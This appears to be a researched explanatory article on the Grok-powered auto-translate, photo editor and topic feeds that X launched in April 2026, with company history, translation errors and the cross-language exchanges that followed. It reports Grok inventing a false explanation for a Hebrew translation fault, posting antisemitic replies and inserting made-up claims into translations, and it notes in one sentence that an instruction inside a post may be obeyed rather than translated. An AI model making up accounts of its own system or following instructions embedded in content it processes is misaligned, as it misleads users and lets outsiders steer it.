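# Grok in X: automatic post translation, the photo editor and topic feeds of April 2026

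## What X released in April 2026

In April 2026, the social network X, called Twitter until July 2023, added three features that run on Grok, a family of AI models made by X's owner, xAI. Auto-translate translates posts in foreign languages without the reader having to tap anything. A new photo editor includes "Edit with words", which lets users type a change for Grok to make. Custom Timelines are single-topic feeds, filled with Grok's help, that subscribers can pin beside the main feed.

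Grok had been inside X since late 2023, mostly as a chatbot that users had to call on. Auto-translate changes what people see as they scroll without their asking, even if they have never opened the chatbot.

### The companies and their names

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and renamed it X the following summer. X Corp. runs the network. Musk founded xAI separately in March 2023, and xAI released the first version of Grok that November. On 28 March 2025, xAI bought X Corp. in an all-stock deal that valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion after debt. Calling Grok X's "in-house AI" is therefore slightly misleading, since the AI developer owns the social network.

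SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, then bought xAI on 2 February 2026, at a valuation of $250 billion, and sold shares to the public in June. xAI became SpaceXAI in July, as Moon reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026). On 4 October Musk promised to rename it again, to SpaceXSI, following President Trump's push to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026). The new name was in use within days. As of December 2026, SpaceX owns SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI), which owns X Corp., which runs X. Grok's developer was still called xAI in April, and most writing about the three functions uses that name.

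SpaceX's share-sale filing of May 2026 gives the best recent figures on the use of X and Grok. According to the trade publication Social Media Today, the filing shows that X had about 550 million users in March 2026, up from 520 million in December, and about 350 million posts a day. X had been claiming 600 million monthly users for two years. The filing also shows about 117 million monthly users for the Grok chatbot, and Social Media Today concludes from this that only around 21% of X's users use Grok. That percentage is rough, because Grok has its own apps and website and some of the 117 million may never visit X.

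Most of what the public knows about the April functions comes from posts by Nikita Bier, who had built two successful social apps before he joined X as head of product in mid-2025. He announced the functions from his personal account, which was often the only channel for news about the app's development, as Hutchinson notes in *Head of Product at X steps down* (2026). On 5 August 2026, Bier announced that he was leaving the job after just over a year. He stayed on as an advisor.

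Posts of this kind are good evidence of what X launched and when, but weaker evidence of how well it works. Hutchinson points out that Bier's claims of growth did not always match X's official numbers. Hutchinson also notes that in February 2026, a week after Musk announced record usage, X's disclosure under European Union rules showed that usage in Europe had fallen by 15% in the second half of 2025.

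### How one model family can do three jobs

A large language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given a passage, it computes how likely each possible next fragment is. The software picks a fragment, adds it to the passage and repeats the calculation, building up an answer one fragment at a time.

A language model can do many tasks by predicting how a passage continues. If the passage is a Japanese post followed by an instruction to translate it into English, the likely continuation is an English version, because the training text includes many languages and many translations. If the passage is the same post followed by a list of subjects and the question of which one fits, the likely continuation is a word such as "robotics", which can serve as a topic label. Engineers therefore do not need to build a separate translator for each pair of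 languages or a separate classifier for each subject.

In photo editing, a language model can interpret a typed request, such as removing a car from the background, but a model trained on images has to produce the altered picture. X calls the whole system Grok. Bier advertised the feature as "Edit with words, powered by Grok", and X's App Store listing says that Grok "also powers the photo and video editing tools in the app", without naming an image model. xAI released an image generator called Aurora in December 2024 and added photo editing to Grok in March 2025. Aurora or a successor may well produce the pictures in X's editor, but this is a guess based on xAI's product history.

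"Grok" is a brand name that covers many versions of xAI's software, which differ in size and speed. Bier gave no version number in his statements about translation and photo editing. X handles 350 million posts a day, so it has an obvious reason to use a small, cheap model wherever one is good enough. The quality of the flagship chatbot is therefore a poor guide to the quality of translations in the feed.

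None of the nine projects on SpaceXAI's public code page is devoted to translation, the photo editor or Custom Timelines. The page includes the algorithm behind X's main feed, last updated in September 2026, and the prompts (standing written instructions to the model) for the Grok assistant and for the Grok account that answers people on X. The prompts date from November 2025, before the April launches.

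### The feeds and the subscription

The home screen of X has two main tabs. Following shows posts from accounts the user follows. In For You, the main feed, a recommendation system adds posts from accounts the user does not follow and ranks the posts with a model derived from Grok's architecture. Translation matters more in For You because people mostly follow accounts they can read, while the recommendation system can pick posts from anywhere.

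X Premium is the name of both X's paid subscription and its middle tier. X sets out the terms on its Premium help page. The iOS prices below come from the App Store listing of November 2026 and are higher because of app store fees. All prices vary by country.

| Tier | US price on the web | US price in the iOS app | Ads in For You and Following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | from $3 a month or $32 a year | $4 a month or $42 a year | No reduction |
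| Premium | from $8 a month or $84 a year | $11 a month or $114.99 a year | About half as many |
| Premium+ | from $40 a month or $395 a year | $50 a month or $490 a year | None, apart from occasional sponsored content |

Premium and Premium+ subscribers can also get the blue checkmark, which under Twitter marked notable accounts whose identity the company had verified. It now means the account has an active subscription and has passed X's eligibility review.

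About 4.4 million people, or 0.8% of X's users, subscribe to Premium or Premium+, according to SpaceX's filing, which leaves Basic subscribers out of the count. The filing says SpaceX plans to grow X partly by increasing engagement, converting more users to Premium and earning more advertising revenue per user. X's advertising sales were only $1.8 billion in 2025. Custom Timelines, which X first offered only to subscribers, fit the aim of converting more users to Premium. Auto-translate gives every user more posts to read, which could increase engagement.

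### What Grok already did in X

xAI first offered the chatbot to Premium+ subscribers and in March 2024 opened it to everyone on X Premium. People could also tag the Grok account in a reply and get a public answer, for instance an explanation of the post above. These public answers sometimes went badly wrong. In July 2025, after an update, the account praised Adolf Hitler and posted other antisemitic replies.

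Grok had been translating posts on X for most of a year before X made translation the default for everyone. Social Media Today reported that in June 2025 X began to phase out Google Translate as its main translation provider in favor of its own AI.

Users could also reply to a post, tag Grok and ask it to edit the photo in the post, which Engadget's *X has a slightly more functional photo editor now* describes as "far more freewheeling" than the April editor. In December 2025 X added a button for editing other people's images with Grok, first in the app and then on the web (*X (Twitter) adds a button to edit other people's images with Grok*, 2025). Users made sexualised images of women and children with these tools, and in January 2026 X restricted image generation through Grok's replies to paying subscribers. The April editor is in the post composer, where people prepare a picture before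 they publish it.

### The three releases

Bier announced auto-translate and the photo editor on 7 April 2026 and Custom Timelines two weeks later.

| Date in 2026 | Function | Who could use it at launch | Who can use it in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Auto-translate | All users worldwide, as the rollout reached them | All users, on the terms announced in April |
| 7 April | Photo editor with "Edit with words" | Users of the iOS app | Users of the iOS app; on Android, only testers had it in July, and its status since then is unclear |
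| 21–22 April | Custom Timelines | X Premium subscribers on iOS | Users on iOS and, since 20 July, Android; whether all of them must still pay is unclear |

Auto-translate had the widest reach from the start. Readers who prefer the original can switch it off through a gear icon. Bier said that the translations had "improved substantially over the last couple months" but gave no measurement. The timing is curious because the feature makes it easier for posts to find readers in other countries. Weeks earlier, in March, Bier had announced that X would pay creators more for views from their own region, partly because people abroad were posting about American politics for the money. Musk cancelled that change before it took effect.

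The photo editor added drawing, text, a blur for hiding parts of a picture, and the Grok function. Bier called drawing and text "long-overdue". *X releases a new Photo Editor on iOS* (2026) covers the same tools.

Custom Timelines had the smallest audience at launch. Subscribers could use an add button next to the Following tab to choose from more than 75 topics, from design to real estate, according to MacRumors' *X Rolls Out AI-Powered Custom Timelines for Premium Users*. On the same day, X began to roll out Snooze Topics, which temporarily reduces posts on a chosen topic in For You. X was also closing Communities, its older groups for shared interests, because so few people used them, though it had reported 650,000 posts a day there only two years earlier. Social Media Today suggested that the new feeds might serve as some kind of alternative.

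X promised the photo editor and Custom Timelines for Android "soon". Bier later said the wait was because X was rewriting its Android app, which made it hard to keep the Android and iOS versions level (*X launches new video editor on iOS*, 2026). The rewrite took more than a year, during which some Premium subscribers tested the new app under the name X Lite. X released the new app on 20 July 2026.

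*X launches rebuilt Android app and details the changes* (2026) is the most detailed account of that release, written by a web developer who had used the old and new apps side by side for more than a year. The new app had Custom Timelines and Snooze Topics, which on Android hides a topic for 24 hours. It did not have the photo editor, which X still limited to X Lite. The wait described as "soon" had therefore lasted three months for the topic feeds and would last longer for the editor. Bier said at the time that many later features would come to Android first.

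It is unclear whether Custom Timelines still require a subscription. MacRumors described the April launch as "early access" for subscribers, which implies that X meant to offer the feeds more widely. X's App Store listing of November 2026 presents them as something people can use in the app and does not include them in its list of Premium benefits. X may have opened them to everyone, or the listing may just be loosely worded marketing copy, since it does not give the terms of access for each function.

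## How X translates posts automatically

Suppose a woman in Osaka posts "昨日食べた" (literally "ate yesterday"), and X recommends the post to a man in Chicago who reads only English. He sees the post in English with a small label, "Translated from Japanese". X's staff have described part of how this works. The rest of this account comes from journalists who used the app, or from inference.

| Step | What happens | How outsiders know |
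|---|---|---|
| Detection | Software works out that the post is in Japanese | Journalists have described it, but the method is unknown |
| Decision | X checks the reader's languages and settings | Mostly inference from the settings on offer |
| Translation | Grok writes an English version | X's staff have said so |
| Display | The feed shows the English text with the label | Users see it in the app |
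| Return | The reader opens the Japanese original | Users see it in the app |
| Opting out | A gear icon by the label turns off translation from Japanese | Bier announced it, and users see it in the app |

Detection is easy in this case. 昨日 is also a Chinese word, but べた is in a script that only Japanese uses. Short posts in the Latin alphabet and posts that mix languages are harder.

X decides whether a user needs a translation based on their language settings and past use of X, according to Techish's *The Hilarious (and Wrong) Ways Grok on X Auto-Translates Kenyan Posts* (2025). People who know several languages can list them all in the app's language settings, which PiunikaWeb (2026) thought would "probably reduce aggressive auto-translation", though nobody outside X knows how much the list affects X's decision.

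X may well store each translation Grok makes and reuse it for other readers of the same language, since translating a popular post again for each of them would waste a lot of computing power. This is a guess, and X could instead be translating posts on demand.

Reports differ on whether the translation replaces the original post or appears below it. Users complained in 2025 that it replaced the original. In April 2026 the Ukrainian site razomua.media described it as appearing directly below. PiunikaWeb's instructions from the same month fit the users' description better, because they include tapping the translation's header or the three-dot menu to bring back the original. If the translation does replace the original, readers who partly know the language can't compare the two at a glance.

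The gear icon opens a switch for automatic translation from that post's language, such as "Automatically Translate Indonesian" in an example from VOI, an Indonesian news site. Once the reader turns it off, later posts in Indonesian appear in the original, each with a "Show Translation" button. Someone who reads four languages may therefore have to turn off several switches. In August 2025, Techish found a single switch for all automatic translation.

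These controls are all for the reader. The woman in Osaka sees her own Japanese text and has no particular reason to check the translation that the man in Chicago reads under her name.

### From Google Translate to the worldwide launch

Before X changed the default, readers had to tap a link to translate a foreign-language post, and Google Translate produced most of the translations. X switched to Grok on its website in June 2025 and in the mobile app a couple of weeks later, according to Techish. By 12 August, when Techish published its complaint, Grok was automatically translating posts in Kenyan users' feeds.

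The same year, xAI engineer Ray Hotate announced in Japanese that X had released auto-translate to "all the U.S. users", Social Media Today reported. The feature translated posts into English from "[n]ot only Japanese but languages from around the world", wording that suggests Japanese came first.

X had released automatic translation in the United States before March 2026. Hotate had announced it there in 2025, and Techish had already explained how to switch it off. However, Cubbins (2026) reports that the feature "first went live" in late March 2026, only in the United States, and that X added an off switch after some people asked for one. X may have withdrawn the default after the complaints of 2025 and relaunched it in March, or the March version may have reached people whom the earlier one had missed.

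The worldwide launch date, 7 April, is more certain. Aimuengheuwa (2026) reported in *X Rolls Out Auto-Translate Globally, Adds Grok-Powered Photo Editor on iOS* that the rollout began late that day. Cubbins expected it to take some days to reach everyone. Bier credited the engineers Hotate and Yuki Arano, and the rest of their team.

X's staff announced no list of languages with the launch. Outlook Business' *X Launches Auto Post Translation Feature* names 21 without giving a source. They include Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic and the larger European languages, plus six widely used in India: Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu, Malayalam and Urdu. Swahili, Hebrew and Dhivehi, the language of the Maldives, are missing, although Grok had translated from all three before April. So the list is either incomplete or limited to the languages X officially supports, which are fewer than those Grok will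 attempt.

### How a language model translates

A dedicated translation system, such as the classic version of Google Translate, learns from sentences paired with human translations. It can only translate, usually one sentence at a time, and its engineers decide in advance which languages it covers.

A large language model needs an instruction to translate, and translations are only a small part of the text it learns from. Like a dedicated translation system, it chooses words by probability. The dedicated system looks for an English text *y* with a high P(*y* | *x*), the probability of *y* given the foreign post *x*. The language model looks for a high P(*y* | *x*, *c*), where *c* is everything else in its input. That always includes the instruction. It can also include the post that the author was answering, the author's earlier posts or the content of an attached photo, if X's engineers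 choose to supply them.

The post from Osaka shows why *c* matters. 昨日 (*kinō*) means "yesterday" and 食べた (*tabeta*) means "ate". A Japanese speaker can leave out both the eater and the food when the listener can work them out, and the verb has the same form for "I", "she" and "they". An English translation needs a subject and usually an object.

If the woman is answering a friend who asked whether her sick cat has eaten, the right translation is "She ate it yesterday" or "He ate it yesterday", since the Japanese doesn't specify the cat's sex. If she has attached a photo of noodles, it is "I had this yesterday". Without such context, a translator will probably write "I ate it yesterday", because people who leave out the subject in a post are usually writing about themselves. The most literal translation, "I ate yesterday", would be worse in all three cases because in English it suggests that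 she has eaten nothing since.

Whether Grok can tell these cases apart depends on what X sends it along with the post, which outsiders do not know. If X sends only the post, Grok has to guess, as a dedicated translation system would. A wrong guess hardly matters in a post about food, but in a post about who hit whom or who took the money, a wrong pronoun can turn an accusation into a confession. Readers of the English translation cannot tell that the pronoun was a guess.

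Language models have some advantages over dedicated translation systems for a social network. Their training text includes a great deal of slang, joking and argument, while the translated documents that dedicated systems learn from tend to be more formal. Language models can also match the tone of a post. But they may add to or change what the author wrote, by explaining a joke, softening an insult or filling a gap with something plausible. If a post contains an instruction, the model may follow it instead of translating it, because the post and X's own instruction to translate reach the model in the same stream of text.

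A language model will usually produce some translation even from a language it barely knows, and the English will be as fluent as in its translations of Japanese posts. A dedicated translation system that doesn't support Dhivehi can't translate a Dhivehi post, so the reader finds out that the language isn't supported.

### How good the translations are

Bier said the translations had "improved substantially over the last couple months", which puts the gains in roughly February and March 2026. A proper test would run the old and new versions on the same posts, then have bilingual judges count the errors or software score both versions against human translations. It would need separate results for each language, since progress in Japanese may not carry over to Swahili. Bier published no such test. He was also comparing Grok with an earlier version of Grok, so his claim doesn't show how it compares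 with Google Translate.

Social Media Today quoted a summary of how users reacted in 2025 to the first version of Grok's translations. According to the summary, most users strongly preferred Google's translations and some were thinking of leaving X. Grok wrote the summary, so it is poor evidence of how many people felt this way. Social Media Today thought later Grok models had made the translations more accurate, but wasn't certain.

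Beyond that, most of the public evidence is individual mistakes that people shared because they were funny or alarming. These examples show how the system fails, but they can't be used to calculate an error rate on a network with hundreds of millions of posts a day.

Techish's examples from Kenya are mostly in Sheng, a slang that mixes Swahili with English. One football fan wrote that he would rather stay at home than pay someone 700 shillings for a ticket. Grok translated this as "I can't buy a seven hundred ticket for someone", which makes him seem to be refusing a favour rather than refusing to overpay. The phrase *kwa mtu* can mean either "from someone" or "for someone", and the writer had left out the word "shillings". As with the Japanese post that didn't say who was eating, the meaning depended on context, and a translator who knew that the thread was about ticket touts would have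 understood it. In another post Grok left the Swahili word *sasa* ("now") untranslated, as if it were a name.

According to Techish, Grok did not support any Kenyan language and matched each post to the nearest language it did support, such as Hindi or Arabic. The ticket example does not seem to fit this explanation, because Grok got most of the sentence right, including the number. That suggests the model can translate a fair amount of Swahili but makes mistakes with slang and when context is missing.

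The most serious documented error was in the translation of a post by India's prime minister, Narendra Modi. In late January 2026 he posted in Dhivehi to thank the president of the Maldives for his good wishes on India's 77th Republic Day. NDTV's *Grok AI Mistranslates PM's Maldives Post, Inserts "Anti-India Campaigns"* shows both texts. Modi had sent greetings, promised to keep working together and wished the people of the Maldives prosperity. According to Grok's translation, the Maldives had hosted celebrations of India's 77th Independence Day, and its government had taken part in "anti-India campaigns" and been "at the forefront of the protests".

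The wrong version opens with "Sukuriyya", which is close to the Dhivehi for "thank you", and later refers to "this Sukuriya government", as if the word were a name. The number 77, India and the Maldives are all correct. The model seems to have recognised a few words and built likely sentences around them. Protests against India's influence had been a big subject in Maldivian politics, so text that mentions both countries often mentions the protests too. This is an interpretation of a single output, and only X could confirm it, but it fits how language models tend to handle languages that are rare in their training data.

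Grok's team later updated the translation, according to NewsX, but screenshots were already circulating. The correction depended on many people noticing the error, so a shopkeeper in Malé whose post was mistranslated as badly would have been much less likely to get one.

In November 2025, people who tapped "translate" on some Hebrew posts got a message that Hebrew was "not currently supported for translation", while other Hebrew posts were translated normally. Al-Bab's *How X got into a muddle over 'inflammatory' posts in Hebrew* (2025) recounts that when users asked the Grok chatbot why, it answered that X had chosen not to translate Hebrew posts that AI had classed as "inflammatory", a story that spread widely. But according to The Forward's *Grok said Hebrew translation was disabled on X — but it's not*, users soon found the same message on harmless posts, and the rumour seems to have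 begun with an advertisement for a pop group's new single. The Forward concluded that the chatbot had made up its explanation. X had not officially commented when Al-Bab published its article, so the cause of the fault remained unknown.

A chatbot has no special knowledge of the software around it unless its makers provide that information. Grok's answers about how X works, including how X translates posts, are therefore not statements by X, although users and some journalists treated them that way.

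In July 2026, three months after Bier's claim, Grok translated some innocent posts into pornography, and the writer Parker Molloy posted screenshots. *Twitter's "AI" translate feature is deep into hardcore pornography* (Holwerda, 2026) describes some of them. In one, the caption of a video of a man making coffee became a sentence about masturbation on a commercial flight. In another, the translation presented a video game clip as a sex video with a stepmother. Holwerda, a former translator, found the results funny in isolation but thought they were dangerous in practice, because in many places a woman could be hurt if her family believed she had written such a thing, and she would be unlikely to see the translation before they did.

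Holwerda's explanation is that xAI trained Grok on a lot of pornography without safeguards. That might account for the vocabulary, but it does not explain why a coffee video would trigger it. Many languages have everyday words with an obscene second meaning, and Grok may be making these mistakes by picking the wrong meaning, though this is also a guess.

Bier may still have been right about average quality. A system can improve across millions of ordinary posts and still produce a few terrible translations, which are the ones people screenshot. But the July errors were in plain descriptions of videos, which should be relatively easy to translate, so rare languages and heavy slang cannot be the whole problem.

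### Whether translated posts train Grok

Some press coverage of the April launch warned that auto-translate sends people's posts to xAI. The headline of razomua.media's *X Replaces Google Translate with Grok* also claims that users' translated posts "are training Musk's AI". The article argues that anyone who leaves auto-translate on is helping to improve the model, and that they can stop this through the gear icon.

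X's own documents support part of this. On its Grok help page, X says it may share public posts with xAI to train Grok and other models, together with users' "interactions, inputs and results with Grok". X's privacy policy, in force since 15 January (X, 2026), also allows X to train AI models on "the information we collect and publicly available information". Neither permission depends on translation, so xAI may train on the Osaka woman's post as long as her account is public and she has not opted out.

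razomua.media seems to have misread one line of the help page, which mentions "translations" among the data that may go to xAI. The line is about people who speak to the Grok chatbot, whose words Grok may transcribe or translate.

The gear icon changes what a reader sees and has no stated effect on training. Users can withdraw permission to train on their public data and their use of Grok under "Privacy & Safety", then "Data sharing and personalization", then "Grok & Third-party Collaborators". Making an account private also keeps its posts out of training, according to X.

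So translating a post that was already public changes little, though it might add two things to xAI's data. The first is the translation itself, if X counts it among the "results" of using Grok. X's wording leaves unclear whether scrolling past a translation counts as interacting with Grok. A model's uncorrected output is also not very useful for training it to translate better. The second is the reader's behaviour, which may be more useful. If a reader keeps opening the originals of posts from one language, those translations could be bad. X warns that Grok "will learn from your interactions" with features it powers, even if you opt out. X gives its recommendations as the example and does not mention translation.

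X did not rewrite its rules for the launch. The policy was already almost three months old. *Updates to our Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) lists its main changes, which cover matters such as lawsuits, age checks and harmful content, but not translation. The existing permission to train was broad enough that X did not need to add anything about translation.

razomua.media is on firmer ground about Google. When Google Translate did the work, the text of a post went to an outside company for translation. Now it stays with the companies that own X, and xAI gains the experience of running one of the world's larger translation services.

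In November 2026 Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked X to stop training AI on information gathered by Grok Bot, X's AI agent, because it included material about other people. X confirmed that it had suspended the practice, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*. The request did not concern post translation.

### Translation on Reddit and Threads

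Aimuengheuwa noted that Reddit, the network of discussion forums, had already been testing translation "for some time" when X launched its feature worldwide.

Threads, Meta's rival to X, took longer to make translation the default. It already had a manual "translate" option at the end of each post, and in June 2026 it said it was working on translation for live chats. On 6 December, *Threads tests automatic post translations* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported a test that automatically translates Chinese, Japanese and Korean posts into English for people in the United States.

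Threads' test resembles X's American stage, which also translated posts into English, but it covers only Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Most Americans would struggle to read these languages even roughly, so few will miss the original text. Japanese and Korean freely drop subjects, and Chinese often does, so Threads, like X, will have to guess at missing pronouns. Some Threads users have already objected, much as X's users did in 2025, that automatic translations are not always accurate and that hiding the original could confuse conversations.

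## What happened when posts crossed languages

X had a translate button for years, but Japanese conversations stayed mostly among people who could read Japanese. The button only helped readers who saw a post and were curious enough to tap. Most people scrolled past, so X's recommendation system, which learns from likes and replies, had little basis for showing Japanese posts to Americans.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that X shows a Japanese post to 1,000 Americans. If they have to tap a button to translate it, perhaps 20 do and 5 like the post. With automatic translation, all 1,000 can read it, and if only 3% like it, it gets 30 likes. The system treats those likes as a sign that similar people would enjoy the post and shows it to more of them, whose likes and replies spread it further.

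According to *La traduction par IA, nouvel eldorado des radicalités en ligne* (Mendès France, 2026), Musk wrote on 29 March 2026 that Grok's automatic translation and recommendation of posts from other languages was starting to work. By then, Americans were finding their feeds full of Japanese posts. The reference site Know Your Meme attributed this to both translation and changes to the recommendation algorithm, in a summary carried in Ground News' *Japanese-American X / Twitter Crossover* (2026).

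Having to tap a button had also warned people that they were about to read a machine translation. Unseen Japan's *Japanese Social Media Auto-Translation* argues that many readers now don't notice that a post has been translated, and take every word as the author's own. X labels its translations, but the label is small.

### The barbecue exchange

On 26 March a Japanese manga artist who posts as Futoshi SLIM shared a drawing of American service members getting excited about bacon. It was set in Sasebo, a port city with a US naval base, at a *yakiniku* restaurant, where diners grill meat at the table. Former service members replied warmly with memories of their own.

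Within two days another Japanese user, @hotcake_kun_, posted a photo and wrote that he hoped to join an American barbecue someday. Hundreds of Americans replied, according to *Japanese Social Media User's BBQ Wish Goes Viral*, a report by KPEL News, a Louisiana radio station. They invited him to Texas, the Carolinas and, for mutton, Kentucky. He thanked them and said he was surprised that the rules of barbecue differ from state to state. He added that he was having yakiniku for lunch and asked them not to be shocked by how thin the slices were.

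KPEL's English version of his first post begins "I like this photo of American men and meat". The Japanese is closer to "If we're talking about American men and meat, this is the photo I like", which sounds like he is joining a conversation already under way, presumably the one about the drawing. The English sounds unprompted. Nobody minded the odd sentence, since it was only about barbecue.

At first, automatic translation may have run mainly in one direction. Americans could read Japanese posts without doing anything, while many Japanese users probably still had to tap a button to read the replies. Hotate, one of the engineers behind the feature, did not announce until 30 March that X was extending it to Japanese-language users, in a post reproduced in King of Computer Media's *Maybe it's better if you don't understand?* (2026).

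American posts then spread in Japan too. One was about southern barbecue, and another greeted "my Japanese friends" and showed a bottle of cola with salted peanuts floating in it, a southern habit called "Farmer's Coke". A columnist at the Asahi Shimbun, one of Japan's largest newspapers, wrote about the cola post in Vox Populi's *Shades of hope and danger in X's automatic AI translation quirk* (2026). The column, as quoted in Asia Business Daily's *"Rebuilding the Tower of Babel", "The Largest Cultural Exchange Ever"*, also observed that some people were rethinking their views of countries they had thought they disliked.

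On 7 April Sarah Rogers, an American undersecretary of state, told reporters that she had "many, many new Japanese Twitter followers" after a trip to Japan and South Korea. She did not think it was a coincidence that the surge of friendly posts was between America and Japan, and credited the two countries' stable relationship, according to Jiji Press' *U.S. Welcomes Growing Exchanges with Japan via X*. A simpler explanation is that X had started with translation between Japanese and English, so people in other pairs of countries had not yet had the same chance to exchange friendly posts.

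Reports of the exchange often cited large view counts. Unseen Japan gives about 24 million views and 81,900 likes for the drawing. These are X's own figures, which outsiders cannot audit. Unseen Japan also writes that the post reached "tens of millions of readers overseas", but the view count doesn't establish that, because it includes views in Japan and can include the same person more than once. King of Computer Media, a Taiwanese technology site, cites The Japan Times for a figure of nearly 50 million, but that figure is for a different post, about neighbours at a US base having a barbecue.

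On 30 April Patrick St. Michel, who writes about Japanese pop culture, said in St. Michel (2026), *The World Wants A "Convenient Japan"*, that this connection "forged by brisket" already felt like ancient history. The episode had also left St. Michel "queasy", perhaps partly because, as the title suggests, foreigners were enjoying a version of Japan that suited them.

### What Chinese-language readers found

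China blocks X, so people there need special software to reach it, and many of its Chinese-language users live elsewhere. 黄瓜汽水 (2026), a humour writer for the Chinese site Huxiu whose pen name means "Cucumber Soda", writes in *推特是全世界人民的弱智吧* that users found their home pages had turned into their own language overnight in late April or early May. That was about three weeks or more after X announced the worldwide launch. X may have added Chinese translation late, or its recommendation system may have taken time to bring in foreign posts.

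Much of the article describes people discovering that strangers share their small troubles. Someone complained in Spanish that nobody with a tattoo can find work, and Korean and Japanese speakers were surprised that the prejudice existed outside Asia. A 23-year-old Turkish user said they still throw their phone aside and pretend to study whenever someone enters the room, a reflex many Chinese readers had thought was theirs alone. Women complained in Japanese, Portuguese, Spanish and Arabic about men, and warned one another against romanticising foreign men.

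The translations impressed the writer 黄瓜汽水, especially those of swearing. 黄瓜汽水 found Grok less stiff than Google Translate and less obviously artificial than ChatGPT. When a Korean user cursed a company for opening the same job application six times, Russians in the replies marvelled at how natural the swearing sounded. This is one writer's opinion, and a translation that sounds natural can still be wrong.

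Some jokes worked surprisingly well in translation. A Japanese user asked why China does badly at team sports and so well at individual ones. A Chinese user answered with a vulgar twist on a proverb: scattered, we are a sky full of stars; gathered, we are a pile of shit. Japanese readers compared it to classical poetry. During the football World Cup in June, someone proposed that the loser of the match between the Netherlands and Japan should pay reparations to Indonesia, which both had occupied. A Japanese user suggested that the two countries pay together.

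Other jokes depended on knowledge that foreign readers might lack. When someone asked why China never plays in the World Cup, one user replied that Chinese football was so strong that the United States had sanctioned it. Chinese readers, who know how weak their team is, found this very funny. A reader who knows little about football has no obvious way to tell that it is a joke, even from an accurate translation.

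An ugly episode in the article began in June. Indian users, annoyed by Chinese remarks about dirty Indian cities, took an old Chinese list of occupations (scholars, farmers, artisans and merchants) and presented it as a caste system that still existed. They drew pyramid charts and began using *shang*, the word for merchants, as an insult. They also used unrelated pictures and videos as evidence. They claimed that a streamer dancing was a low-caste farm girl forced to perform for her superiors, and that a train attendant eating a snack behind the seats was a sign of segregation.

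One post's caption claimed that a video showed how 90% of China looks, but according to the video's Chinese subtitles, the place was a slum in Manila. Anyone who could read Chinese saw at once that the caption was false, but translating the post would not have revealed this to anyone else unless the software also read the text inside the video. Automatic translation can therefore spread a false caption to readers of many languages without translating the evidence against it.

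黄瓜汽水 tells this story from the Chinese side, with some contempt for the Indian posters, so the article is a poor guide to who provoked whom. It also doesn't show that translation caused the quarrel. Many Indians on X write in English, and Chinese users could already have read their posts with the old translation button. Automatic translation would mainly have brought in more spectators, including the Europeans and Americans who, according to the article, told the Indian posters that they were not fooled.

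### Hostility and unexpected readers

Despite the friendly exchanges between Japan and America, Reddit users were asking by mid-April why racist Japanese posts kept appearing in their X feeds. A Black American who gave her age as 17 wrote that she had loved Japanese music and anime and had once wanted to visit Japan, but had lost all respect for the Japanese after reading what thousands of them posted about Black people and immigrants. King of Computer Media counted 1,945 upvotes and more than 1,035 comments on her post.

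Readers were drawing conclusions about a country from the posts the recommendation system showed them. The site estimates that Japan has about 75 million active X users, so even thousands of racist accounts would be a tiny share of them. Their posts could still make up a larger share of what foreigners see, because posts that infuriate people attract replies and quotations, which can spread them further. One popular Reddit answer made this argument and added that racists in different countries had now found one another.

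Reddit voters favoured the harsher reading. A comment calling Japan one of the most xenophobic countries in the world received 2,597 upvotes. Another user pointed out that judging all Americans by what Americans post every day would mean hating them too, and received 267. King of Computer Media agreed with the first commenter, describing the Japanese as xenophobic "as a nation". It also wrote of "tens of thousands" of newly exposed racist remarks but did not say who had counted them.

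Some Japanese users were dismayed for the opposite reason. Kanon Aoki, a former television presenter, wrote that it was frustrating to watch "a tiny fraction of Japanese people" anger the world by mocking foreign things, according to Al Bawaba's *X accused of ruining Japan's reputation by former TV presenter*. Neither Aoki nor the angry Americans had a count of hostile posts, but both could be right about what they had seen, since a small minority can write many posts.

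Mistranslation can also make readers angry about something the author never wrote. Yuu Kamiya, a novelist who speaks Japanese and Portuguese, warned of this in a post on 1 July, calling X's translations garbage. The post received around 84,000 likes.

Some people never wanted an international audience. 黄瓜汽水 describes a man who lamented in Spanish that his penis was too small. X showed the post to enormous numbers of people, and he asked why so many were coming to look. He had posted in public, but before April the post would probably have reached a few hundred people who shared his language. Asia Business Daily, a Korean newspaper, quotes a user who compared the new X to waking up and finding "an Italian guy and an Indonesian lady rummaging through my fridge". That post had 9.92 million views. The paper also found Korean users discussing K-pop, national politics and feminism with foreigners,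 while Reddit users exchanged instructions for turning the feature off.

Writing in Nigeria, Adeyinka (2026) said in *Did Elon Musk Unite or Divide The World With Translated Twitter Posts* that translation had cleared up some stereotypes and created others, and that it encouraged bigots who know their targets will understand them. Adeyinka also blamed translation for "diaspora wars", quarrels that broke out once groups could read what others thought of them. The article identifies no particular posts, so it is better evidence of how the feature was seen in Lagos than of how often such quarrels happen.

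### French politics for foreign readers

Some people saw the new audience as an opportunity. Mendès France, who studies online extremism, follows the case of Brivael Le Pogam, the head of an AI start-up. *Le Monde* counts Le Pogam among the figures of the French far right online. He was posting in French when Musk began to reply to him. In July he commented on Musk's post about the politician Marine Le Pen, and Musk answered "Oui". In October Argentina's president, Javier Milei, who posts only in Spanish, shared a long text Le Pogam had written in French about ending public broadcasting.

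Getting Musk's attention could have practical results. On 1 August Alice Cordier, who leads the far-right women's group Némésis, complained in French that X had suspended several Catholic accounts. Musk replied "Checking", and the accounts were back within the hour. Cordier thanked Musk and also thanked Le Pogam for his help, so translation was at most part of the reason Musk noticed.

The largest test came with protests and violence in France on 17 and 18 October. Le Pogam said he had gained 40,000 followers in two weeks, and he credited translation across the whole network for much of the success of such stories abroad. He had a following to promote, but he also had good reason to know where his new readers came from. By then he had begun posting in English, which suggests he took the foreign audience seriously.

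Alliance4Europe, a group that works against disinformation, found that about 3% of French posts about the unrest between 11 and 18 October blamed migrants or Islam, compared with almost 19% of English posts (Saillofest, 2026, *Comment des acteurs étrangers ont attisé la colère autour des manifestations*). English speakers therefore read a markedly different account of the unrest from the one most French people were writing.

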